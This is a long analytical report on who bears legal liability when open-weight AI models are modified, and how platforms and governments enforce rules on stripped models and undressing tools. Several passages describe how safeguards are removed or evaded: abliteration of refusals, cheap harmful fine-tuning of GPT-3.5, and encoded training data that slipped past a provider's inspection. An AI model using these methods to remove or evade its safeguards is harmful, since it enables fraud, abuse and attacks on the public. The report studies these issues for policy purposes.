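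Orrick's exception probably doesn't apply to Tomás and Ines, even though hobbyists usually post models under their own account names. The Act covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The Commission lists uploading a model to a public repository as one way of placing it on the market, but a hobbyist who gives a model away probably isn't engaged in commerce. A maker who charges for a premium version would have a much weaker argument that the Act doesn't apply.

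A lab can also shift its legal duties to companies that use its model. If the lab clearly excludes the EU when it releases the model, and a company builds it into a product for the EU anyway, the European Commission regards that company as the model's provider. The company could then have to document training it had no part in.

The company is the provider of its own app, regardless of who counts as the provider of the model. Schnurr (2026) explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that a company can become the provider of a high-risk system just by using a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose, such as ranking job applicants, even without changing the weights. Software that advises patients on medicines may count as a medical device, which can also put it in the high-risk class.

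High-risk status would require the company to manage risks and have the app assessed, but those rules don't apply yet. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, postpones them so that technical standards can be ready first. Schnurr puts the new dates in late 2027 or 2028.

Schnurr also points out a problem that will remain after the rules take effect. Regulators judge changes to a high-risk system against its first official assessment, which records what the system is for. A general-purpose system has no such assessment. If human-resources staff use an AI office assistant to summarise CVs and some then start using it to compare candidates, nobody can say exactly when its purpose changed. Derivatives with no stated purpose, like Ines's merge, are even harder to judge this way.

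### Whether removing safeguards is a significant change

Tomás wanted only a warmer tone. Deliberately removing the model's refusals would have taken just as little computing, but it might have made a "significant change" in the model's risk.

The guidelines allow this reading, because the computing figure is only an indication of whether a change is significant. Technology's Legal Edge, a law blog, describes the assessment as case by case. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* warns that a test based on computing may miss changes that take little computing but substantially alter a model's behaviour and risks. However, the European Commission's *General FAQ* treats the one-third figure as the condition itself, and says most fine-tuning does not meet it. Neither the guidelines nor the FAQ is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

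The case for treating the removal of safeguards as significant is weak for a model without systemic risk, such as the lab's. Removing refusals barely changes what the model can do. The Act also defines systemic risk as specific to the most advanced capabilities, so a less capable model has no systemic risk to increase. Most of the uncensored models that Sokhansanj tested probably had no systemic risk either.

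The case is stronger for a model that does have systemic risk, because many more people can use its dangerous abilities once the refusals are gone. The modifier could still find two defences in the guidelines. The better one is that the Commission shifts duties to modifiers partly because the original provider can't foresee what large modifications will do, whereas any lab that publishes weights can foresee that someone will strip the refusals. The modifier could also argue that if adding safeguards doesn't take a model out of the systemic-risk class, removing them doesn't significantly change its systemic risk. This argument is probably poor, since the Commission does accept safeguards as a way to reduce the risk.

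The one-third guide seems to have remained unchanged through 2026. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note made a review of computing thresholds a priority for the year, but set aside work on the criteria for systemic risk. Mayer Brown dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026, but probably means 18 July 2025. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, a newer FAQ from the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, discusses how duties may vary with both the level of modification and control over the result. That could give regulators more room to act on safeguard removal, but it doesn't set a new test. The legal scholar Hacker calls the legal implications of modifying models "highly uncertain", which is still a fair description.

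### What open-source developers need not do

The AI Act also exempts many open-weight developers from duties that would help people who modify their models. A provider that qualifies as open-source does not have to write technical documentation for regulators, prepare information for companies building on the model or, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

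To qualify, the provider must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, charge nothing for access, and let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence doesn't qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires large companies to seek extra permission, as Meta's Llama licence does for services with over 700 million monthly users. The Commission does accept narrow, proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger safety or fundamental rights.

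The Commission justifies the exemption by arguing that open models are already transparent. This is only partly true for Tomás, who can inspect every weight but can't tell from them how the lab tested the model's advice on drug doses. He may have little to pass on to Ines, who would then have even less to give the company.

### Who pays under EU product liability law

Petra's best chance of compensation is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive. It applies to products placed on the EU market from 9 December 2026. If the company launched its app before then, the old rules would normally apply. But as the legal information service DataGuidance explains, a substantial change made through a software update counts as a new supply of the product, so switching the app to a different model in January could bring it under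 the Directive.

The Directive expressly counts software as a product. Its recitals, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, describe providers of AI systems as manufacturers. Petra must prove that the app was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but she doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, given its foreseeable uses and the needs of its intended users.

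The company is the app's manufacturer and is also liable for defective components it built in, including Ines's merge. It can't avoid liability by blaming Tomás or Ines, or by disclaiming it in its terms of service. A court could reduce the award if Petra was partly at fault, for instance by ignoring a clear warning on the packet.

Tomás and Ines will probably owe her nothing. The Directive excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If the lab's licence restricts how people use the model, the model may not count as free and open-source, but this hardly matters for a hobbyist, because a maker who never supplied the model commercially has a separate defence that they did not place it on the market.

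If Tomás had sold his version, he could count as its manufacturer, because the Directive applies to anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then markets it. Unless product-safety rules set their own threshold, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions:

1. It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee.
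2. It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the existing one or increases the risk.

This test has no computing threshold, and the Commission's FAQ confirms that the one-third guide applies only to the AI Act. A fine-tune costing a few dollars could therefore leave Tomás outside the AI Act's duties for providers but make him a manufacturer in a product liability case. If the lab's risk assessment had predicted that people would remove the model's refusals, someone who deliberately did so could argue under the first condition that the change was foreseen and therefore not substantial.

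A modifier can also escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part of the product that the modification did not affect. This defence makes sense for a car with new brakes and a faulty airbag, but it is much harder to apply to a model, which has no separate part that produces advice on medicines.

### The lab's defence

Petra could also sue the lab as the maker of a defective component. The lab gave the weights away, but a company can supply a free product as part of its business. Its main defence would be that the defect probably did not exist when it released the model. It could test this by putting Petra's question to the original model many times. If the original reliably warned against combining the two remedies, a court would probably conclude that the defect arose later. If the original made the same mistake, the lab could be liable alongside the company, and Petra could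 claim the full amount from either.

Petra's lawyers might reply that the lab remained in control. Under the Directive, someone else's modification of a product is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" it. If that modification is substantial and causes a defect, the manufacturer can't use the defence that the defect arose later. An open licence does authorise modification, so on a literal reading the lab might be liable for what Tomás did. Courts may well reject that reading, since it would make commercial open-source developers liable for changes by strangers, but labs can't be sure until a court rules on the point.

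Suing a foreign lab is difficult. The Directive lets injured people instead sue the product's importer or the lab's authorised representative in the EU. But a provider that qualifies for the AI Act's open-source exemption does not have to appoint a representative, and it may be hard to identify an importer for a file that anyone can download.

### How the presumptions help Petra

An outsider could hardly prove which of several billion weights caused a bad answer. The Directive therefore lets a court order the company to disclose evidence once Petra has made a plausible case. The court must also presume that the app was defective in any of these situations:

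- The company fails to disclose relevant evidence that it has.
- The app broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- The harm came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.

If Petra saved the conversation, the third ground may be enough, because telling a customer to take a double dose of paracetamol looks like an obvious malfunction in an app about medicines. Once she has established the defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if such defects typically cause that kind of injury. If the case is still too complex to prove after disclosure, she may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut each presumption.

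Petra can therefore win against the company without ever learning about Tomás or Ines. The company may find it harder to recover its money from anyone else. It may know only the name of Ines's account, and it can't disclose training records it never received. The second ground will be less useful until the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, because Petra can't yet rely on a breach of them.

The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover unfair treatment or a slanted answer to a political question. If a biased loan model like Seth and colleagues' turned down an applicant, the applicant would have to rely on discrimination law or other national rules. Product liability therefore doesn't cover many of the differences between derivatives' ethical settings, even when those differences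 matter a great deal to the people affected.

### The European dispute over new liability rules

The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 to make it easier to sue over careless conduct, but withdrew it in 2025. The European Parliament debated reviving it on 22 October 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members called the withdrawal a mistake and wanted AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to a phone charger that explodes, and asked for rules that also cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook.

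Petra's case partly supports each side. The Product Liability Directive already holds software companies liable for injuries, as it does other manufacturers, so the charger comparison understates existing law. But the AI Act doesn't compensate anyone, and its high-risk rules have not taken effect. New rules on careless conduct would most help people whose losses the Directive doesn't cover, such as the rejected loan applicant. They could also apply to hobbyists, unless lawmakers again exempted non-commercial makers.

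### What California and New York cover

The two main American state laws on advanced AI would not apply to Tomás or Ines. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier developers", who train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. Training the lab's 70-billion-weight model took about a sixteenth of that. The strictest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

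On the natural reading of SB 53, a hobbyist who fine-tunes a model above the law's computing limit does not become a frontier developer. The model itself stays over the limit, because the law counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning. But a frontier developer is a person who has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train the model, and a hobbyist might add only 10¹⁸ to somebody else's 10²⁶. A company that used more than 10²⁶ operations to modify another developer's model would be covered.

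New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 covered developers that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models, and included some distilled models that cost more than $5 million to make. Amendments agreed with the governor then brought the act's definitions close to California's. Neither version covers a person who only fine-tunes a model cheaply. Both states leave enforcement to public officials, so Petra could not sue for damages under either law.

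### Foreseeability and intervening acts

In the United States, Petra could bring a negligence claim under state law. She would have to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure foreseeably caused her injury.

Nobody could have predicted the exact sentence the app produced, but *Acting with AI* (2026) discusses the argument that courts should ask whether the general kind of failure was foreseeable. A company selling advice on medicines can foresee that its model will sometimes give dangerous advice. The paper accepts that this foreseeability helps establish a duty of care, but finds that it leaves the harder problem of dividing fault among several parties. It proposes using logs of what the user and the system did as the main evidence. A log would show what the app told Petra, but not whether the lab's training, Tomás's examples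 or Ines's merge produced the mistake.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) mentions a disputed formula for reasonable care, in which a person is negligent if the probability of harm multiplied by its size exceeds the burden of preventing it:

P × L > B

Suppose a pharmacist would charge $5,000 to check answers to common questions about medicines. If the app has a 1 in 500 chance of causing a $5 million injury, the expected loss is $10,000, and the company is negligent if it skips the check. If Tomás's little-used model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing the same injury, his expected loss is $50, so he isn't negligent. Ten thousand hobbyists like him would have a combined expected loss of $500,000, but checking all their models would cost $50 million. With these invented figures, it makes sense to test the product that customers use and not every model behind it.

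The lab would argue that Tomás's fine-tuning was an intervening act, a later event that breaks the causal link between the lab's conduct and the injury. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* considers the similar case of a user who tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards. The developer would have to identify the user and prove that the user had bypassed the safeguards, and might also have to show that the safeguards were adequate. The lab could use a lineage test to show that someone had changed its model, but it might never identify Tomás.

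American courts generally don't let a defendant avoid liability by blaming an intervening act it should have foreseen. This weakens the lab's argument, because researchers have shown repeatedly that even harmless fine-tuning can reduce a model's refusals. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) notes that a company's internal safety reports can serve as evidence of what it foresaw. A lab that tests how its safeguards hold up under fine-tuning may therefore produce evidence for Petra. Skipping the test is also risky, because courts have found defendants negligent for failing to obtain readily available information.

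Releasing the model isn't unreasonable just because the lab foresaw the change. The lab could point to the benefits of open weights, its warnings to developers and the company's failure to test the app. Its defence would be weaker if it had advertised the model as a safe base for medical products.

Petra might also argue that the app or the model was a defective product. American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) describes *Nazario v. ByteDance*, in which a New York trial court let product-liability and negligence claims over the design of algorithms go ahead. That ruling means only that the claims were arguable, and the case did not concern a modified model.

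One of the liability proposals of autumn 2026 came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to Stanciuc, he suggested a framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, after the break-in at Hugging Face. It could matter for open-weight developers such as Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3. A liability rule for derivatives would still have to settle whether the original developer stays liable once someone else has changed the model. The proposal wouldn't help Petra, whose injury didn't involve hacking.

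### What each party can know

Each party in Petra's case controlled something that the others could not see. *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the limit on how far along a supply chain any one party can see. *Position is Power* (2025) gives the example of system prompts, the standing instructions that companies add to a model. The model's answers depend on all of these instructions, but each company often knows only its own.

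*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem among larger organisations. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not how people will use the models. Companies that adapt the models know more about their use but often have less technical skill. Some risks arise only when parts are combined. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one system rates patients' surgical risk and another uses the rating to set alarm levels. A sound update to the first can make the second less reliable, even though nobody has changed the second. Similarly, Tomás's model and the role-play model might each have answered Petra correctly, but the merged model did not.

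Better maps of who supplies whom would help, but only partly. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) starts from 36 large model developers and uses over 13,000 public documents, such as news reports and company blogs, to trace relationships among about 9,700 organisations. Its map could show a regulator which companies depend on the lab, but it covers organisations rather than individuals, so it is unlikely to include Tomás or Ines.

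### Proposals for dividing the duties

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, compare three approaches. Governments could regulate the people who modify models, require original developers to reduce the risks of modification, or rely on existing liability law and voluntary guidance. They recommend that governments start with guidance and duties for original developers, then monitor harm from modified models before deciding whether to regulate modifiers too. This caution fits their finding that surprisingly few verifiable cases exist of a modification causing concrete harm.

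Original developers usually have the money and expertise to do more. If the lab fine-tuned its own model before release and published the results, Tomás would get useful warnings for free. But Williams and colleagues acknowledge that many other measures, such as monitoring modifications, are impractical for open models. Strict duties might also lead developers to forbid modification altogether.

Regulating modifiers directly would put duties on people who know what they changed. It would also cover a large and varied group, many of whom couldn't pay for a serious evaluation. Williams and colleagues therefore suggest narrowing the group:

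1. Rules already cover the original model.
2. The modifier has significantly altered its safeguards, intentionally or knowingly, or has another reason to believe that the change could create an unacceptable risk.

A modifier who meets both conditions would register with the authorities and show either that the risk remains acceptable or that new measures control it. People who deliberately remove safeguards might be few enough for registration to be practical. Sokhansanj's search found only about 1,300 such accounts, and many of the original models they modified would fall outside the rules. However, the people regulators most want to find are also the least likely to register. A small maker could probably afford to register, but not always to produce evidence that the model is still safe.

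The second condition works less well for accidental changes. Tomás altered the safeguards unknowingly and didn't test them, so he would probably have no duties. If he had tested them and found a problem, he might have had to register, which gives hobbyists a reason not to test. Williams and colleagues would let a warning from the original developer count as a reason to believe that a change is risky. But if the developer warned that any fine-tuning might weaken refusals, the rule would cover nearly every modifier and lose the narrow scope that makes it practical.

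Orrick proposes that the original provider use contracts. A licence could require modifiers to report changes, allow audits and pay any fines they cause. This could work between a lab and a corporate customer, and would give the lab some of the information it lacks. But Tomás couldn't afford to cover a large company's fines, and the lab has no contract with Ines if she got the model from him. The lab could also lose its open-source exemption if it imposed heavy conditions.

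Reed and colleagues would divide responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. The regulated business using the AI would remain primarily responsible. The essay on dri.es takes a similar view, but Reed and colleagues also consider what each party knew and could have prevented, which lets them distinguish a hobbyist with full control of the weights from a lab with a testing team. The drawback is that liability would remain uncertain until a court or regulator worked out each party's role after the harm.

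When a commercial product causes harm, the seller is the most practical party to hold responsible first. Petra's company chose the merge, knew customers would ask about medicines, and earned money that could pay for tests and insurance. It didn't need to know the model's ancestry to ask a pharmacist to check the answers. The lab could then answer for defects already in its original model and for any misleading claims about how safely others could adapt it. Small companies would still face real costs, and some would reasonably choose a better-documented model instead of Ines's merge.

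This arrangement requires a seller. If a fraudster downloads a model stripped of its safeguards and uses it to write phishing messages, the victim has no seller to sue. The victim must find the fraudster or prove that someone who helped make or distribute the model should have prevented the fraud.

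## How rules are enforced, and what escapes them

A fraud victim who can't find the fraudster may still want the fraudster's model taken out of circulation. A government or hosting site that tries to do this has to find the model, establish what it does, identify its maker, decide that it breaks a rule, remove it and stop it from returning. If each step had an independent 80% chance of success, all six would succeed only about a quarter of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26).

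### Finding the models

Many people who strip a model's safeguards say so openly, which makes their models easy to find. Hugging Face listed about 600 models labelled "abliterated" in 2024 and over 6,000 by May 2026, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story carried by Michigan Public. Abliteration removes refusals by editing a model's weights directly instead of retraining it on new examples. It grew out of a 2024 finding by Andrew Arditi and colleagues that a small part of a model's internals can determine whether it refuses a request. Removing refusals used to take an expert, but free software can now do it within minutes.

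The security company ThreatDown counted 75 new models with their safeguards removed in July 2025 and 822 in April 2026. It also counted 22 million downloads of more than 6,000 such models in 30 days. ThreatDown sells protection against threats like these, but its count of models is close to NPR's. Even at the April peak, people uploaded only 27 of these models a day, or about 1% of all uploads to Hugging Face. A few moderators could read that many model pages, so volume alone doesn't explain why the models stay up.

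Uncensored models without a telltale label are harder to find. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, searched for them by mapping 17,104 language models on Hugging Face and linking each one to the models and datasets it came from. They started with 1,218 models and 171 datasets whose status they knew, and a program used the links to classify the rest. For example, if a model's page said nothing about safeguards but listed a training set full of harmful answers, the program would probably classify the model as uncensored.

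The program identified 11,598 uncensored models. Lin and colleagues tested 84 of them, chosen at random, and all were uncensored. By the 3/n rule, up to 3.6% of the total, or about 410 models, could be misclassified. The definition is a bigger problem than the error rate, because it covers any model without proper safeguards, including originals that never had them. One of these, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had over 19 million downloads. The total therefore isn't comparable with NPR's count of abliterated models. The method also depends on makers naming their parent models and training data, so it would miss a model whose page is blank.

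### Establishing what a model does

Hugging Face can check files for malicious software much more easily than it can check how a model behaves. In November 2026 a security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the site and found five with malicious contents, including a hidden Windows program that gives an attacker remote control. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that people had downloaded these repositories 2,428 times before the site disabled them. A scanner can find such a program without running the model, because it is ordinary code in a place that should contain none.

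A weights file doesn't show whether a model will write phishing messages. Someone has to run the model and test it, and Lin and colleagues estimate that installation alone takes at least ten minutes.

Moderators therefore depend heavily on what makers write about their own models, which can be wrong or exaggerated. The maker of one stripped version of GLM-5.3 claims it refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. But in Han and Takahashi's audit, a Llama model labelled "Abliterated" scored nearly as well as Meta's version at declining such requests. A site that removed models by label would lose some that behave much like the originals and miss unlabelled ones that behave worse.

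### Identifying the maker and the users

A hosting site can suspend an account without knowing who owns it, but it needs the owner's identity to stop them from opening another. A government that wants to fine or prosecute someone needs a name and an address, and usually the cooperation of the country where that person lives. The uploader may also be the wrong person to pursue, since many accounts only compress and repost other people's models.

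Businesses that sell access to these models are easier to identify, because they have customers and take payments. Lin and colleagues searched seven directories of AI tools and found 188 web applications, 52 of which used uncensored models. One of the 52 reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. The applications offered erotic role-play, uncensored chat, help with hacking and malicious code. At least a quarter of the uncensored models behind them were used in breach of their licences.

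The same study found 229 open-source applications that used uncensored models, and 32 listings about such models on three underground forums. Experienced forum users gave newcomers scripts and instructions for building cheap substitutes for the chatbots that criminals sell. This is good evidence that criminals share the models, but it doesn't measure how much crime results. Lin and colleagues class erotic role-play and storytelling as cybercrime. Some of that material involved children, but role-play between adult characters is legal in many countries, so the 52 applications may not all have been criminal.

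There is even less evidence about individual users. NPR mentions someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored model to research an attack. It also mentions a cybercrime forum where someone wanted to make scam calls and another user recommended a tool for removing safeguards. Neither account shows that a model made a crime possible. Better evidence will be hard to get, because people can run these models offline on their own computers, where the developers can't see what users ask.

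### Deciding whether a model breaks a rule

Hugging Face's content policy bans material "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", as quoted in *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, part of ConductAtlas' archive of companies' terms. The policy also bans content that attempts to generate malicious code, sexual content made without explicit consent, and all sexual content involving minors. Uploaders must take steps to reduce the risk that others will use their models to produce child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. A catch-all clause lets the site act against other content as the technology changes.

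None of the clauses that ConductAtlas quotes mentions removing a model's safeguards, so whether a model stripped of them breaks the rules depends mainly on whether its maker designed it for harm. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the news site Transformer, shows that Hugging Face has applied this test unevenly. In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. In November, the same account still offered an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1 and another stripped version of GLM-5.3, which users could download after accepting conditions.

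Other accounts made the purpose just as clear. One described its GLM-5.3 derivative as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claimed that the model had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face didn't answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one such model and left the others. Users may have reported only the one it removed, since Lin and colleagues describe the site as stepping in only after a report.

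The dispute is partly about what it means to design a model for harm. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a popular tool for removing safeguards, told Stokel-Walker that the process merely turns a model into "an answering machine". He calls the safeguards censorship and objects to a few companies deciding what everyone else may ask. On this view, a model without safeguards is like a search engine, and only the person who misuses it has done anything wrong.

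Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but thinks it is worse to give everyone a model with the safeguards already removed. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology quoted by the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks. Arditi, whose research made abliteration possible, is torn, and would like researchers to look for ways to customise a model without removing nearly all its safeguards.

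Defenders have real uses for a model that will discuss attacks. In *Be Ready Before the Attack*, a guide on Hugging Face's own blog, Boudier (2026) uses the company's break-in to advise others to set up an open model before they need one. Law-enforcement agencies may also want to simulate how a terrorist would use such a model. But these uses support open weights more than they support removing a model's refusals. A security team needs a model that will analyse malicious code, and it can get one without removing refusals about child abuse or explosives.

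The risk also depends on what the original model can do. Stokel-Walker cites Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and that a version without its safeguards complied with every harmful request in a separate test. A small model that complies with any request but can't write working code is much less dangerous. Hugging Face's policy, as ConductAtlas quotes it, is based on purpose and includes no test of ability.

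A rule about stated purpose is also easy to evade. The maker of the banned model could delete "offensive" from its name and upload the same weights. GitHub's test for tools that make synthetic media is broader. It considers a project's configuration, marketing, documentation and links to outside sites, as well as the help its maintainers give users. A maker can't evade this test by renaming a project, but moderators have to spend longer on each case and will sometimes disagree. Hugging Face could reserve these longer reviews for stripped versions of models that have done well in hacking tests, of which there are far fewer than 6,000.

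### Tools for undressing people

Image models that remove a person's clothes from a photograph are a simpler case. The person in the picture hasn't consented, the harm is immediate, and few people defend the practice. Hugging Face already forbids it, and says in *Announcing our new Community Policy* that it treats consent as a central value.

In July 2026 AI Forensics, a European non-profit, published *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a test of how well the site enforces this rule. Bouchaud and Semenzin tested the models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces, which are demos that let people run a model in their browser. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and asked it in plain words to undress them, using no tricks to get past safeguards. Seven of the nine models complied.

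They also collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories, up to 100 in each, and had a language model read the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% checked the output for explicit content, and none checked the user's request or uploaded picture. A language model can misread code, and the 3% covers only filters that the Spaces' makers wrote themselves. But the test of the nine models suggests that other safeguards seldom make up for the missing filters.

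To learn what people ask for, Bouchaud and Semenzin then put up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they received 1,081 distinct submissions in 33 languages, and 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or sexualise the person in the uploaded picture, and 95% of those people were women. About 53 of the sexual requests (6.7%) targeted a minor. Only 3.6% of requests involved recognisable people, so a filter that blocked celebrities would stop few of them.

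Bouchaud and Semenzin consider the 73% a lower bound, because they didn't advertise the Spaces for adult content. It could also be too high for the site as a whole. They counted submissions rather than people, so a few persistent users could have sent many, and new demos may attract users whom other services have turned away. Even a much lower share would mean frequent attempts at abuse. Because the demos run on Hugging Face's own computers, the company could require an output filter on every image-editing Space and shut down any that lacked one. It can't do this to a file on someone's laptop.

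The European Parliament approved a ban on such tools in June 2026 as part of the Digital Omnibus, and it was due to take effect on 2 December. It covers AI systems designed to make sexual images of people without their consent, and systems that lack reasonable safeguards against this use. The second part is more useful for enforcement because a regulator doesn't have to prove what the maker intended. A Space fits the description of an AI system fairly well, but it is less clear how the ban applies to a bare weights file that someone else builds into an app.

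Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* notes that the UK has also taken steps to ban undressing apps. A 2025 law made it an offence to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. That December, the government announced that it would outlaw the tools as well. Laws against supplying tools mainly affect people who offer them openly, but someone who uses a private copy can still be covered by laws against making the images.

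A platform can fail to enforce even clear rules. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens of models on Hugging Face made to produce pornographic images of female celebrities, whose file names made their purpose clear. Moderators could have found these models with a simple search and had no difficult judgement to make. Hugging Face could therefore have enforced its rules much better without solving the harder problems of testing and design.

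### Removing a model and keeping it off

Hugging Face can remove a model, block access to it or close the account. Its user guide, *Moderation*, explains that anyone can report a repository and give a reason, and that each report opens a public discussion. Makers can defend themselves there, and others can see the complaint. But people who want the model also learn that it may be removed, and can copy it first.

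In May 2025 Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, lost its card processor and banned models made to depict real people, citing pressure from payment companies as well as new laws. Payment companies can act quickly because they can drop a customer without proving that anyone committed a crime. They can also drop makers of lawful erotic work, who have little chance to appeal.

Users had already saved many of the banned models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes an archive site that reproduced the old Civitai pages and linked to copies on Hugging Face. Not all of these models produce pornography, and some people use them for lawful purposes. Civitai banned the models because it needed card payments, which people hosting free copies elsewhere did not.

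Models are often copied between sites even without a ban. Lin and colleagues found a third of the uncensored models they identified on five other hosting sites. One of the malicious files from the November scan was still available on Ollama, another source of models, after Hugging Face disabled it. A site that removes a model can alert the others, but they may have different rules, or no staff to enforce them.

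A site's moderators can record the hash of a banned file and automatically reject exact copies. Compressing or slightly retraining the model changes the hash, so this stops only people who don't know that or don't bother to alter the file. An ancestry test might show that an altered copy is related to the banned model, but so are the harmless original model and thousands of its lawful derivatives, so moderators would still have to test how the new upload behaves.

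Some makers are preparing for removals. Weidmann told NPR that he is working to keep his tool available in case sites like Hugging Face take down abliterated models. Anyone who can get the tool and the original model can recreate a stripped version without finding a copy.

### A new owner for Hugging Face

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. In the announcement, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, chief executive Huang (2026) promises that the site will remain open to models from every developer and that users won't need Nvidia chips. He mentions improvements to safety and model evaluation but doesn't say which models the site will allow.

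Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face hasn't changed moderation yet, because Nvidia doesn't expect the sale to close until the first half of 2027. Stan (2026) writes in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* that the US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, and whether Nvidia could use the site to hurt rivals.

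After the sale, Hugging Face could afford many more moderators and far more testing. Nvidia also has a reputation to protect with the 200,000 companies that use the site, and would be an attractive target for lawsuits and regulators. But it sells the chips on which people run open models, so it profits when they spread. The competition inquiry could also make Nvidia cautious. If it removed a rival's model on safety grounds, the rival could complain that the real reason was commercial. To answer that complaint, Nvidia would need published criteria and consistent decisions, both of which the October removal lacked.

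### When the operator keeps the weights

Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model without giving them the weights. The customer uploads training examples, the developer trains the model on its own computers, and the customer uses the new model over the internet. Besides the usual controls over a hosted model, the developer can inspect the examples before training and test the result. It also has a complete list of the fine-tuned models, an account and payment details for each customer, and control of the only working copy of each model. Nearly every enforcement step that is difficult for an open-weight model is easier here.

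Operators still miss some harmful fine-tuning. In 2023 a team led by Xiangyu Qi used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to undo the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. OpenAI could have caught those examples by reading them, but a year later Danny Halawi and colleagues taught GPT-4 to read and write in a code, so that each training example looked harmless. The model then complied with 99% of harmful requests written in the code and behaved normally in ordinary English.

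These attacks got past inspection before and after training, but the operator could still close the account and delete the model once someone discovered the problem. Some hosted services give up that control by letting customers download their fine-tuned models. Tinker, from the American company Thinking Machines, does this with open-weight models. Such services can still refuse a suspicious job or customer, but they can't recall a model that a customer has downloaded.

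A government can also order an operator to withdraw a hosted model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide. Nobody could have switched off GLM-5.3 in this way. Such power can also affect people it isn't aimed at, as when American customers lost access because of a rule about foreigners.

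### Export controls, speech and borders

American export law generally doesn't restrict published information, because anyone abroad can already read it. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted open ones. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

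The most obvious time to enforce a rule is before a model is published, when the developer has the only copy. The American government could in principle require American companies to get a licence before publishing. It has no such power over Alibaba or Zhipu, and most new derivatives are now based on Chinese models. The government can restrict Chinese companies' access to training chips, which may delay their next models but doesn't affect the ones people already have.

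A licensing rule could also conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. American appeals courts have treated source code as speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but have let the government regulate what the code does when it runs. Weights are harder to classify because people share them to communicate research and, in cases like Perplexity's R1 1776, to make a political point, but nobody can read an argument in the billions of numbers themselves. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and advises lawmakers to build speech protections into any licensing scheme anyway.

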